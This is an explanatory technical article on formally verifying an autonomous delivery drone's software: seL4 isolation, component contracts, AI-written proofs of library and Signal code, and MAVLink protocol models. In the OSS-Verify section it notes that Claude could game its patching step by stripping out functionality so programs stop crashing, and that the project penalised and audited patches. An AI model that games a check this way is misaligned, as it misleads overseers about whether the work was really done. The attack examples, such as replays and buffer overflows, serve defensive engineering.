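The machine-code entry for RISC-V is from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and is not on the Foundation's list. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, completed the functional correctness proof for the real-time version in June 2026 and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August.

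The 64-bit Arm result matters most here because no other configuration has both hypervisor mode and the security theorems. When Klein and colleagues described the HACMS aircraft, the proofs for hypervisor mode covered only functional correctness. The new proof had to deal with virtual processors, whose contents can remain in physical registers when the kernel switches to another program. However, the proof still assumes that the kernel's low-level switching code is correct, and the July release fixed a bug in that code that let one virtual machine overwrite another's value in one such register.

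None of the proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores at once. This gap matters for autonomous systems, which tend to need the computing power of multiple cores.

### Retrofitting the Little Bird

Few companies can afford to rebuild an aircraft's software from scratch. The HACMS team therefore developed a procedure for existing systems, called a "seismic security retrofit" after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. Boeing's engineers, who were not formal-methods specialists, did most of the work on the Little Bird.

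To make the next step possible, they first moved the mission computer's existing software, one large program running on Linux, into a single virtual machine on top of seL4. Klein and colleagues stress that this adds no security by itself, because an attacker who gets into the virtual machine still controls everything the old program controlled.

The engineers then split the software into parts. In a simplified version of the design, one virtual machine handles communication with the ground station, another handles the camera and camera-based navigation, and a small component outside both gives them access to the network. The channels between them must carry only what each part needs. Splitting the software further gives stronger isolation but slows communication between parts and takes more engineering time.

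Separating the parts let the engineers rewrite critical ones as native components, which run directly on seL4 without Linux. They rewrote communications, cryptography and the mission manager in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. Ivory rules out many ways of hijacking a program, but doesn't guarantee that the program does the right thing. The engineers left the camera and WiFi software in a Linux virtual machine, which they assumed an attacker could break into.

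The last step is to analyse the whole system by considering what an attacker could do from inside each part. An attacker in the network component could alter or insert packets, but the encryption would stop false commands from getting through. The worst an attacker in the camera's virtual machine could do is send false data to the mission manager, which must therefore check what it receives. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no comparable proofs. The team accepted this because only the mission computer could reach the flight computer. In 2017 the helicopter flew safely while attack software ran in the camera's virtual machine.

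### The same steps on the delivery drone

The drone's engineers would follow the same steps and finish with two virtual machines, one for perception and one for the streaming program. The signature checker, the mission manager and a filter for height requests would become native components. They would also move the radio link and the command handler's signature check from the flight computer to the mission computer, as on the Little Bird, so that no outsider could send commands to the flight computer directly. The policy would allow these flows:

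- radio driver → signature checker → mission manager → flight computer
- perception → height filter → mission manager
- camera images → streaming program → separate video modem

The separate modem prevents the streaming program from interfering with the operator's commands. If the program shared the operator's radio, it could flood the radio driver until a command got lost, and the motors would then behave differently because of the program. That would violate the payload property even if every command that arrived was authentic. The HACMS quadcopter instead sent payload data to the ground through the cryptography component, so its payload property depended on that component never passing the data to the flight computer.

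| Property | Does the architecture ensure it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payload software cannot influence flight | Yes, since no permitted path leads from the streaming program to the flight computer | Fixed time slots, and control over devices with DMA |
| Only authenticated commands execute | Partly, since every radio command must pass through the signature checker | A correct checker, and a mission manager that adds no commands of its own |
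| Keys do not leak | Partly, since only the checker can read the key | A checker that never reveals the key, and no timing channel |
| Loss of the link triggers the fallback behaviour | No | A mission manager that notices the loss and responds in time |

The payload property, which covers the largest body of untrusted code, is the only one that follows from the architecture alone. For authentication and secrecy, the architecture means that only a few small components need to be analyzed, rather than the whole mission computer.

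### From the diagram to the running system

The argument so far is about a diagram of components and the connections between them. A running system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry in their configuration could connect the streaming program to the flight computer. Engineers therefore generate the configuration automatically.

The engineers describe the drone's design in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which records processors, programs, connections and timing precisely enough for tools to analyse. CAmkES, a framework for building seL4 systems out of components, then uses a description of the components and their connections to generate the code that carries messages between components. It also generates a complete list of the objects and capabilities the system should start with. When the drone starts up,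 a small program reads this list and creates exactly those objects and capabilities.

CAmkES also generates proofs about this generated material, because engineers would otherwise have to trust it and would only be replacing one large body of trusted code with another. One proof establishes that the capabilities allow exactly the connections between components that the CAmkES description specifies. Another shows that calling a function in a different component has the same effect as calling it locally. When Klein and colleagues wrote, this second proof covered only one of the three kinds of connection, and the proof about the start-up program applied to a detailed model of the program rather than its code.

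The step from AADL to CAmkES also needed a proof, but the HACMS team's translation tool was mostly unverified. Its successor, HAMR, uses an SMT solver to check that every flow in the AADL model appears in the CAmkES configuration and that the configuration adds no others (Cofer and colleagues). If a bug in HAMR connected the drone's streaming program to the mission manager, this check would catch it.

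### Composing two contracts

The AGREE tool checks whether components that each behave correctly also form a system that behaves correctly. It uses the assume-guarantee contracts attached to the AADL model to verify that each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the components that receive its output, and that all the component guarantees together imply the system-level guarantees.

On the path from the drone's perception software to the flight computer, the filter outputs a height h. The mission manager may add up to five metres to h to clear nearby trees, and it sends on the resulting height r. The flight computer assumes that it never receives a height above 120 metres.

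| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nothing | Nothing |
| Height filter | Nothing | 10 ≤ h ≤ 120 |
| Mission manager | 10 ≤ h ≤ 120 | h ≤ r ≤ h + 5 |
| Mission computer as a whole | Nothing | 10 ≤ r ≤ 120 |

The first check succeeds because the filter's guarantee matches the mission manager's assumption, but the second fails. AGREE could return the counterexample h = 120, r = 125, in which both components satisfy their contracts but the flight computer receives a height it was not designed to handle. Two competent teams can make this mistake when each adds its own margin.

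Lowering the filter's limit to 115 metres fixes it. Then r ≤ h + 5 ≤ 115 + 5 = 120, and r ≥ h ≥ 10. The mission manager's assumption still holds, since any height between 10 and 115 is also between 10 and 120. The proof assumes nothing about the perception software, so it remains valid when an attacker controls that software.

This example has no memory, so checking a single step is enough. For components that remember earlier inputs, AGREE uses k-induction, which shows that the property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. Splitting the problem up by component keeps each check small, which makes it possible to analyze a whole aircraft.

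AGREE assumes that each component meets its contract. Someone still has to show that the filter's code enforces its limit, and seL4 has to ensure that the perception software can't bypass the filter.

### From CASE to INSPECTA

DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme (CASE) turned these techniques into a set of tools called BriefCASE. To protect a component, an engineer selects a standard defence, such as a filter, a monitor or a virtual machine, and the tool inserts it into the AADL model along with its connections and contract. Another tool, SPLAT, generates the code for filters and monitors from their contracts and proves that the machine code satisfies those contracts. The generated programs occasionally pause to reclaim memory, so they are poorly suited to uses where timing must be exact.

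In the programme's surveillance drone, the old mission-planning software runs in a Linux virtual machine. A filter discards malformed flight plans. One monitor raises an alert if a plan enters a forbidden zone, and another if the planner stops responding. Each component runs in fixed time slots, so a compromised planner can't use up the others' processor time.

In another CASE trial, engineers at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, used the tools to build a secure gateway between wireless tablets and the cockpit network of the CH-47F, a large military transport helicopter. Most had no experience with formal methods, but they finished on time and within budget, with some help from the researchers on the specifications. This is good evidence that ordinary engineers can use the tools. It is weaker evidence that the gateway is secure, because the engineers wrote the code for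 the network adapters and encrypted connections by hand, and the seL4 proofs didn't yet cover the helicopter's processor.

A newer DARPA programme, PROVERS, aims to make formal methods part of normal software development. Collins leads one of its teams, INSPECTA. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) describes the team's plans to run AGREE automatically whenever an engineer submits a change to the model and to email the engineer if a proof fails. The team is also changing the seL4 proofs so that supporting a new processor board requires checking a list of conditions instead of redoing a proof.

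INSPECTA's first demonstration on a real mission system came in 2025, when the team ran RapidEdge, Collins' software for groups of cooperating drones, unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. In a simulation that included a development board with the same type of processor as the flight hardware, several drones completed a surveillance mission, and their behaviour matched an earlier flight demonstration. RapidEdge needs more than one processor core, but seL4's support for multiple cores was still under development, so the team hosted one virtual machine on seL4 and simulated the rest of the system, including two RapidEdge applications that didn't fit. The team left the move to the flight hardware for a later phase.

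*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) lists strong isolation and a smaller attack surface as benefits, since the virtual machine has only one connection to the outside. These benefits are modest so far. The demonstration corresponds to the first step of the Little Bird retrofit, a step that Klein and colleagues say adds no security on its own. Mission management, collision avoidance and the autopilot link are all part of the same unmodified RapidEdge software, so the design does not yet protect them from one another. The planned next steps, which include firewalls, a behaviour monitor and possibly several virtual machines, would add most of the protection.

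The 2026 results are mainly about tools. HAMR can now generate monitors that check contracts while the system runs, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Several INSPECTA teams are also building AI agents that write models, contracts, code and tests, with people checking the properties at set points. Collins Aerospace (2026) uses language models to write specifications for the programs that read incoming data, on the grounds that a specification is easier to inspect than code. This division of labour seems sensible because a proof tool can check AI-written code against a contract but can't check whether the contract specifies the right behaviour.

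Another project, ARSENAL, is moving version 2 of the Robot Operating System onto seL4 for US Army ground vehicles. It has two working prototypes, one with a cut-down Linux and one without Linux. Both reduce the damage an attacker can do through the robot software, without making the software itself trustworthy.

### What architecture cannot enforce

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they had theorems about the kernel, its configuration and some of the communication code, but argued only informally from these to the security of the whole aircraft. They thought that a single theorem covering everything was feasible with more work. CASE closed part of the gap by checking the flows between the model and the configuration, but its results still come from separate tools. AGREE relies on SMT solvers, SPLAT on the theorem prover HOL4, and the seL4 proofs mostly on another prover, Isabelle/HOL.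 A structured assurance case links these results, so an error in how one tool's result feeds into the next could go unnoticed.

The method is also limited to properties that the architecture can enforce. It becomes less useful if the connections change while the system runs, or if a property depends on many trusted components or very large ones. On the drone, a compromised perception program can still request a descent to ten metres when it should request a climb, because the filter permits both. False satellite signals reach the flight computer through a connection that the design has to allow. A buffer overflow in the signature checker would give an attacker the key, since the checker is the only component the policy allows to read it.

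## Proving that the code has no exploitable errors

The delivery drone's signature checker reads every packet that arrives by radio, so an attacker can try to exploit any error in its code. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it set aside for a purpose, are the most dangerous because they can reveal secrets or let an attacker run their own code. They are common in parsers, which turn incoming bytes into structured data. In *Hardening Linux's C Code*, Klaus (2026) gives the exposure of parsers and decoders to untrusted data as the reason for concentrating on them when verifying the Linux kernel.

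### A missing length check

In a simplified packet format, the first byte gives the length of the message that follows. The C function below copies the message into a 64-byte buffer called `out`. The radio driver supplies the packet and `n`, the number of bytes that arrived.

```c
int read_message(const uint8_t *packet, size_t n, uint8_t out[64])
{
    size_t len = packet[0];
    memcpy(out, packet + 1, len);
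    return (int)len;
}
```

The function never compares the stated length with `n`. If an attacker sends two bytes and sets the first to 60, the function copies one byte of message and 59 bytes of whatever follows it in memory, which might include the key. If the checker then quotes the message in an error report, the attacker receives those bytes. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed private keys on web servers, was this kind of error. A stated length of 200 is worse, because the function then writes 136 bytes past the end of `out` and may overwrite data that determines which instructions run next.

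A verifier generates a condition for each operation that could go wrong. Reading the first byte requires n ≥ 1, and the copy stays within both buffers only if

1 + len ≤ n and len ≤ 64

Given the negation of this condition, an SMT solver could return n = 2, len = 60. The corrected function rejects such packets:

```c
int read_message(const uint8_t *packet, size_t n, uint8_t out[64])
{
    if (n == 0) return -1;
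    size_t len = packet[0];
    if (len > n - 1 || len > 64) return -1;
    memcpy(out, packet + 1, len);
    return (int)len;
}
```

This version reaches the copy only when n ≥ 1, len ≤ n − 1 and len ≤ 64. These bounds imply the condition for every possible packet, so the solver finds no counterexample.

The test for an empty packet is easy to forget. Without it, when `n` is 0, `n − 1` wraps around to about 18 quintillion because `n` is unsigned, and the length test then accepts any length up to 64. A tester who never sends an empty packet would miss this error.

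The proof assumes that `packet` points to n readable bytes and `out` to 64 writable ones. The verifier must prove this at every place that calls the function.

### How much to prove

Engineers can avoid the memory error without a proof by using a safer language. In safe Rust, every array carries its length, and the program stops if it tries to use an out-of-range index. The attacker can then crash the checker but can't get the key. But an attacker who can crash the checker with one packet can do it again each time it restarts, which cuts the drone off from its operator.

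Rust also has an "unsafe" mode, in which the programmer takes responsibility for some of the compiler's checks. The standard library uses this mode, so even a program written entirely in safe Rust usually depends on some unsafe code. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a public contest to verify the library, which the foundation and the cloud company AWS launched in November 2024.

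Ivory, which the HACMS team used on the Little Bird, is more restrictive. Its programs can't allocate memory as they run, and the length of an array is part of its type, which lets the compiler reject many mistakes. But few programmers know the language, and using it means rewriting existing code.

SPARK is a restricted subset of the Ada language that comes with proof tools. The programmer adds contracts to functions, and the tools try to prove that no index goes out of range, no number overflows and no division by zero occurs. If the proof succeeds, no packet can crash the checker through one of these errors. Equivalent tools exist for C, although C's unrestricted pointers make the proofs harder.

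Code proven free of runtime errors can still return wrong results. For example, a parser that returns −1 for every packet has no runtime errors but rejects valid packets. Full functional correctness requires the code to do exactly what its specification says. If the packet is valid, the parser must return `len` and set out[i] = packet[i + 1] for every i below `len`. Otherwise, it must return −1. The signature checker must accept a command exactly when the signature matches and the timestamp is fresh.

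A functionally correct signature checker can still leak information through timing if it compares bytes one at a time and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can measure the delay precisely enough learns how many bytes were right and can guess the rest one by one. MAVLink signatures have six bytes, so this takes at most 1,536 attempts instead of about 280 trillion.

| Approach | Effect on the missing length check | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
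|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Rust | The program stops instead of reading or writing out of bounds | Crashes, wrong results, errors in unsafe code | Rewriting code |
| Proof of no runtime errors | The proof fails until the programmer adds the check | Wrong results | Contracts, and time spent on false alarms |
| Full functional correctness | As above | A wrong specification, timing leaks | A complete specification and a much longer proof |

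In the drone, it makes sense to prove full functional correctness for the signature checker and the height filter, which are small and have precise specifications. The mission manager is larger and will change more often, so its engineers might prove only the absence of runtime errors and a few important properties, such as its height contract. Safe Rust might be enough for the radio driver, because the driver never holds the key and an attacker who took it over could do little more than someone with a transmitter.

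### From person-years to weeks

Proving functional correctness used to be practical only for very small, very important programs. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C when its first proof was completed in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, 435 lines of C per person-year, one specialist would need more than two years to verify a 1,000-line signature checker. Changing the code later would mean repairing the proof as well.

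Large language models can now write most of these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the task suits them unusually well, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. A model's tendency to make things up therefore does little harm here, whereas in ordinary programming someone still has to find the mistakes.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents used the theorem prover Lean to prove about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code written in Rust. The proofs run to 125,000 lines and cost an estimated few dollars per line of Rust, though this varies widely with the algorithm and the AI model. seL4's proof cost roughly a hundred times as much, about $345 per line of C, assuming a person-year costs $150,000. The comparison is rough because cryptographic routines have detailed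 public standards to verify against and an operating system kernel doesn't.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest demonstration so far used ordinary open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries, in a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem.

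The OSS-Verify project avoided writing specifications by reusing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs open-source libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. Each library comes with at least one fuzz harness, a small program that passes the input to the library. OSS-Verify turned these harnesses into theorems (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026). It compiled the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. Then it combined the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate a statement that the program ends normally on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote a proof of this statement, and the small core of the theorem prover Rocq checked it.

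When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, and OSS-Verify generated a new statement for the patched program. Claude could cheat at this step, because the easiest way to stop a program crashing is to remove most of what it does. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

The proofs cover 239 harnesses and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A checker verifies the proofs, so nobody needs to read them, but the tokens, the units of text that an AI model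 reads and writes, still cost money. Lim and colleagues list token cost among the things the approach still needs to reduce.

Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to generate.

The theorems apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs that contain all their library code. Where Claude had to fix a bug, the theorem covers the patched library and gives no assurance about the old version. Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes, as well as specifications for the harnesses Claude failed to verify. Lim and colleagues counted 32 libraries with public proofs, so outsiders can rerun the checker for about a quarter of the libraries.

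In a few cases, Anthropic also proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test the description, the team ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so differed because of known edge cases.

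### Verifying Signal's compiled code

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved harder properties of a single program. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how the system's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. It gives the proof's length as more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, a figure from the accompanying paper.

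The theorems cover a small command-line program built on Signal's code library. They cover setting up a session between two people and exchanging messages, but not generating keys. The work took four weeks and depends on about 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. To check that the specifications could catch real mistakes, the team put two old bugs back into test versions, and the agents proved that each violated a security theorem.

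This result is closer to the drone's signature checker than OSS-Verify is, because it concerns cryptographic security and covers code for 64-bit Arm processors, which are common in drones. But it is still about a messaging program on an ordinary computer.

### Choosing what to prove

The choice of specification matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading data in pieces. A caller opens some data, reads from it repeatedly and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the amount of data remaining, but it uses the total size as the limit. If the data is 64 bytes long and the caller reads 40 bytes twice, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

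A typical fuzz harness for this library opens the data, reads once and closes it. The first read always starts at position 0, where the total amount of data equals the amount remaining. OSS-Verify's method would therefore produce a valid proof that the harness never crashes, even though any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with "verification harnesses", which can turn their input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules permit. For example, a library might let a program read a file only between opening and closing it. The harness has to enforce these rules, or the proof would fail on the caller's mistakes. A proof about such a harness covers every program that uses the library correctly.

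The prover now has to deal with sequences of any length, so it needs an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every call preserves. Here the invariant is that the reading position never exceeds the size:

position ≤ size

The invariant that position is at most size holds at the start because the position is 0. If each read takes at most size − position bytes, the new position is at most position + (size − position) = size, so each read preserves the invariant. With the faulty limit, two reads of 40 bytes move the position to 80, which exceeds size, and the proof fails at the point in the code where the bug is.

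An AI workflow wrote verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. On average, these harnesses call 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. For cJSON, a library for reading JSON, the new harness calls 100% of the functions, up from 6.5%. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two cryptography libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because harnesses that large would be too hard to review. They found new bugs just by fuzzing with the new harnesses. They released the harnesses as challenges for others to prove, so it is not yet clear how much harder the stronger theorems are. For real libraries, the invariants would have to describe complicated data structures in compiled code, which could offset much of the work that AI saves.

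Mathematicians have the same problem with machine-checked proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs were 379 times as large as the statements people had to check. But the statements used 218 custom definitions, and four weeks later experts were still arguing about whether one of them meant what OpenAI said it did. A specification for the drone's mission manager would also need custom definitions, for terms such as "fresh command" and "lost link", and fewer experts would look at them.

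There is a good argument for using these tools before the specification is complete. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which a few short prompts to Claude produced a formal model of some of Anthropic's software and 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct. Proving correctness still requires people to choose the right properties and assumptions.

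### Below the source code

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which may contain bugs. Even a correct compiler can break a security property that the programming language doesn't define. Suppose the signature checker overwrites a temporary copy of the key with zeros after using it. The compiler may delete the instruction that writes the zeros because nothing reads them. The program's results are the same, so every theorem about them remains true, but the key stays in memory. Compilers can also undo a programmer's efforts to make a comparison take the same time for every signature.

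One remedy is a verified compiler such as CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the C program does. That proof covers the program's results but not its timing or leftover data, so it doesn't help with the forgotten key. Another remedy is to prove that one compiled program matches its source, as the seL4 team did for some processors.

OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code prove properties of the machine code directly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for x86, the architecture of most desktop computers and servers, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. Verifying machine code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base and works for any programming language. However, recompiling the program changes the machine code, so the proof may need redoing for every release.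 This matters less if an AI model can redo the proof with little effort.

OSS-Verify shows how easily the program covered by a proof can differ from the one in use. The programs in the paper contain extra checks for memory errors, which developers normally leave out of shipped software because they slow it down. Applying the result to the shipped version requires a further argument about the compiler, which the proof itself doesn't need.

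The software around a verified program can fail too. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed a version of zlib written and verified in Lean (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The program's ZIP file reader, which the proof did not cover, could also run out of memory because it used a length field from the file without checking it.

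The theorems assume that the processor follows the formal model and that memory keeps its contents. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory locations so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring ones. If the drone's memory chips are vulnerable, the streaming program might alter the signature checker's memory this way, without exploiting an error in the checker's code or violating seL4's access policy.

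### What a drone would still need

The AI-written proofs of 2026 cover general software, so vehicles and robots need separate evidence. OSS-Verify's programs read one input and exit, while the drone's signature checker must run for the whole flight. The checker also stores the latest timestamp, so its proof needs an invariant that holds across any sequence of packets. The 64 MB limit is unlikely to matter because a MAVLink packet is at most 280 bytes long.

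The checker also runs directly on seL4, so the proof needs a model of seL4's services instead of a model of Linux. The flight software has to respond to sensors and interrupts, often while running several tasks at once, and OSS-Verify's single-threaded model doesn't cover this.

A proof that the checker always finishes doesn't show how long it takes, and a slow response could make the drone miss a command to climb. Engineers would also have to calculate the checker's longest possible running time on the drone's processor and show that it fits within the checker's time slot.

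Even so, the signature checker looks like a good first candidate for an AI-written proof, because it is small and has a precise specification. A proof for the mission manager would be harder to evaluate, because much of the difficulty is deciding what the manager should do when the link fails or its inputs conflict.

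## Verifying the command and data links

Even a signature checker with no coding errors can accept a command it should reject, because an attacker can record a genuine command and send it again later. The flaw is in the protocol, the rules for what each side sends and how the other side responds. Engineers can verify a protocol before writing the code. The delivery drone depends on several protocols, including those for its operator's commands and for messages between its own programs.

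### Messages as terms

Most protocol verification tools use a symbolic model, in which a message is an expression, or term, instead of a string of bits. The term senc(m, k) stands for the message m encrypted with the key k, and an equation defines what decryption does:

sdec(senc(m, k), k) = m

Only someone with the key can learn anything about the encrypted message, and the key lets them recover all of it. The term mac(m, k) is a message authentication code, which MAVLink calls a signature. No equation reverses it, so nobody can extract the key from it.

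The usual attacker in this model is the Dolev-Yao attacker, named after the two computer scientists who described it in 1983. The analysis assumes this attacker controls the radio link and can read, block, alter and replay all traffic on it. They can also send any message they can build from what they know, but they can't break the cryptography, for example by guessing a key.

### A command with an authentication code

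Suppose the ground station and the drone share a secret key k. To send a command m, the ground station transmits the pair ⟨m, mac(m, k)⟩. The drone recomputes the code and accepts the command if the two codes match. The model records the event Send(m) when the ground station transmits and Accept(m) when the drone accepts. The first property to prove is that every accepted command was once sent:

Accept(m) at time i ⇒ Send(m) at some time j < i

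The attacker never learns k, because the ground station uses it only inside mac, and no operation can recover it from the result. Without k, the attacker can't compute mac(m, k), so they can only have codes that the ground station transmitted. The drone accepts m only if mac(m, k) comes with it. The ground station must therefore have sent m earlier, which proves the property.

This argument would fail if the drone used the same key and message format for its own status reports, because an attacker could send a report back to the drone as a command. Including the sender's name in every message prevents this.

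The property allows replays. Suppose the drone is hovering at ten metres and the operator sends "descend 2 m" once. An attacker who records the message and replays it four times can bring the drone to the ground, although every command the drone accepts is one that the operator sent. Specialists call the property non-injective agreement. Injective agreement is stronger because it requires a separate sending for each acceptance. Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, express it as a formula, which for the drone becomes:

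Accept(t) at i ⇒ Send(t) at some j < i, and no other Accept(t) at any i₂ ≠ i

Here t is the data the two sides agree on. If t were only the command, the formula would also rule out the operator deliberately sending "descend 2 m" twice, so t must include a value that changes each time a command is sent.

A counter is the simplest choice. The ground station increases a counter c for each command and transmits ⟨c, m, mac(⟨c, m⟩, k)⟩. The drone stores the highest counter it has accepted and rejects any message whose counter isn't higher.

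| Event | Drone without a counter | Drone with a counter |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station sends "descend 2 m" as command 7 | Descends to 8 m | Descends to 8 m and stores 7 |
| Attacker replays it | Descends to 6 m | Rejects it, since 7 is not above 7 |
| Attacker replays it three more times | Reaches the ground | Rejects all three |

The earlier argument still shows that the ground station sent every accepted pair (c, m). The ground station never reuses a counter, so it sent each pair only once. The drone's stored value only increases, so the drone accepts each counter at most once. Together, these facts prove injective agreement. Engineers therefore have to make sure the drone keeps its stored value when someone changes the battery. Otherwise, an attacker can replay everything from the previous flight.

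The counter doesn't prevent delay. An attacker could record "descend 2 m" while jamming the drone's receiver, then deliver it a minute later, when a child is underneath. Injective agreement would still hold if the drone had accepted no newer command. A nonce, a random number used only once, can prevent this. The drone sends a nonce n, the ground station replies with ⟨m, mac(⟨n, m⟩, k)⟩, and the drone discards n after accepting one reply or after one second. The code can't be computed before the drone chooses n, so an accepted command is at most a second old. This requires an extra message in each direction, and some systems lack the bandwidth and time for that. *Set-π*, by Bruni, Mödersheim and colleagues, analyses CANAuth, a protocol for networks inside cars that uses counters for this reason.

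### How ProVerif and Tamarin search

The two leading tools are ProVerif and Tamarin. Both cover any number of protocol runs, or sessions, at once. ProVerif translates the protocol and the attacker into rules of the form "if the attacker knows these terms, they can learn this one", then combines the rules to see whether they can lead to a violation. In the query syntax that Baelde, in *Protocol Equivalences*, sets out, the drone's two properties without a counter are:

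```
query m:bitstring; event(accept(m)) ==> event(send(m)).
query m:bitstring; inj-event(accept(m)) ==> inj-event(send(m)).
```

ProVerif gains speed by treating the attacker's knowledge as a set that only grows. This overestimates what the attacker can do, so the method is sound but can report attacks that don't exist. For example, Bruni and colleagues explain that, in this approximation, a receiver that accepts a message once will accept it any number of times, so ProVerif reports a replay attack even on a protocol whose counter works. Their extension tracks which values are in a set, such as the counters the drone has already accepted.

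Tamarin represents the system's state as a collection of facts, which rules can remove and replace. A simplified rule for the drone's receiver is:

[ Last(old), In(⟨c, m, mac(⟨c, m⟩, k)⟩) ] —[ Accept(c, m), old < c ]→ [ Last(c) ]

The rule consumes the old counter value and stores the new one, so an old message no longer works in Tamarin's model. To check a property, Tamarin assumes a violation and searches backwards for everything that must have happened first. If every possibility leads to a contradiction, the property holds. If one leads back to a valid start, Tamarin returns it as an attack.

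Either search can run forever. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) explains that secrecy is decidable for a fixed number of sessions, but that no algorithm can settle every case when the number is unlimited. With the drone's counter, a backward search can trace the stored value to an earlier command, that command's stored value to one before it, and so on without end. The user can often fix this by adding a lemma, an intermediate statement that Tamarin proves by induction, such as "the stored counter never decreases".

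More complex mathematics makes the problem worse. Many protocols agree on fresh keys using Diffie-Hellman, a method based on multiplying exponents, but the tools had left out some operations that an attacker could use, such as adding exponents. Giampietro, Sasse and Basin (2026) extended Tamarin to cover them. Comparing terms in the full theory is undecidable, so their procedure approximates it and may not finish. *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif* (2026) instead converts Tamarin models so that ProVerif can analyse them too.

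### MAVLink models and an empty proof

In *PAVE-MAVLink*, Wray and Wang (2025) used a language model to write formal models of MAVLink 2 for ProVerif and for nuXmv, a general model checker. In the models without cryptography, an attacker could inject commands, and the same attack worked in simulation and over the air on physical drones. The attack no longer worked after they added encryption based on the ChaCha20 cipher. In *Symbolic and Safety-Centric Formal Verification of MAVLink for Autonomous eVTOL Systems*, Mak, Yang and colleagues (2025) found attack paths in a model of MAVLink on self-flying electric aircraft and also proposed cryptographic repairs.

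The symbolic model can make encryption look stronger than it is. In the model, an attacker can't change part of the encrypted message senc(m, k), but with ChaCha20 alone, flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the command. A drone therefore also needs an authentication code. Secure Pprzlink, a protected drone link that Galois describes, combines ChaCha20 with the Poly1305 authenticator and uses a formally verified cryptographic library.

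A property can also hold in a model for the wrong reason. Chantre, dos Santos and Rosa, in *Modeling Secure MAVLink Protocol in the Tamarin Prover*, report a proof that a drone never accepts the same sequence number twice. They intended the receiving rule to check that a number is new. But in the printed rule, accepting a message requires the fact "this number has been received", which no other rule creates, so the drone in the model can never accept anything and the proof is vacuous. The secrecy property also holds trivially. It only forbids the attacker from learning the key in the same step that creates it, which can't happen in Tamarin, so it would hold even if the ground station broadcast the key a moment later.

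Tamarin Prover's *Property Specification* includes the usual check for vacuous truth as a lemma called "executable". This check would have shown immediately that the drone never accepts a command. It is especially important when a language model writes the formal model, because people may read that model less carefully than one they wrote themselves.

### Old permissions in ROS 2

ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, can encrypt messages and control which programs may send or receive them. Its security tools, SROS2, rely on the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard. Each program, or node, has a permission file that lists the message channels it may use and is signed by the system's owner.

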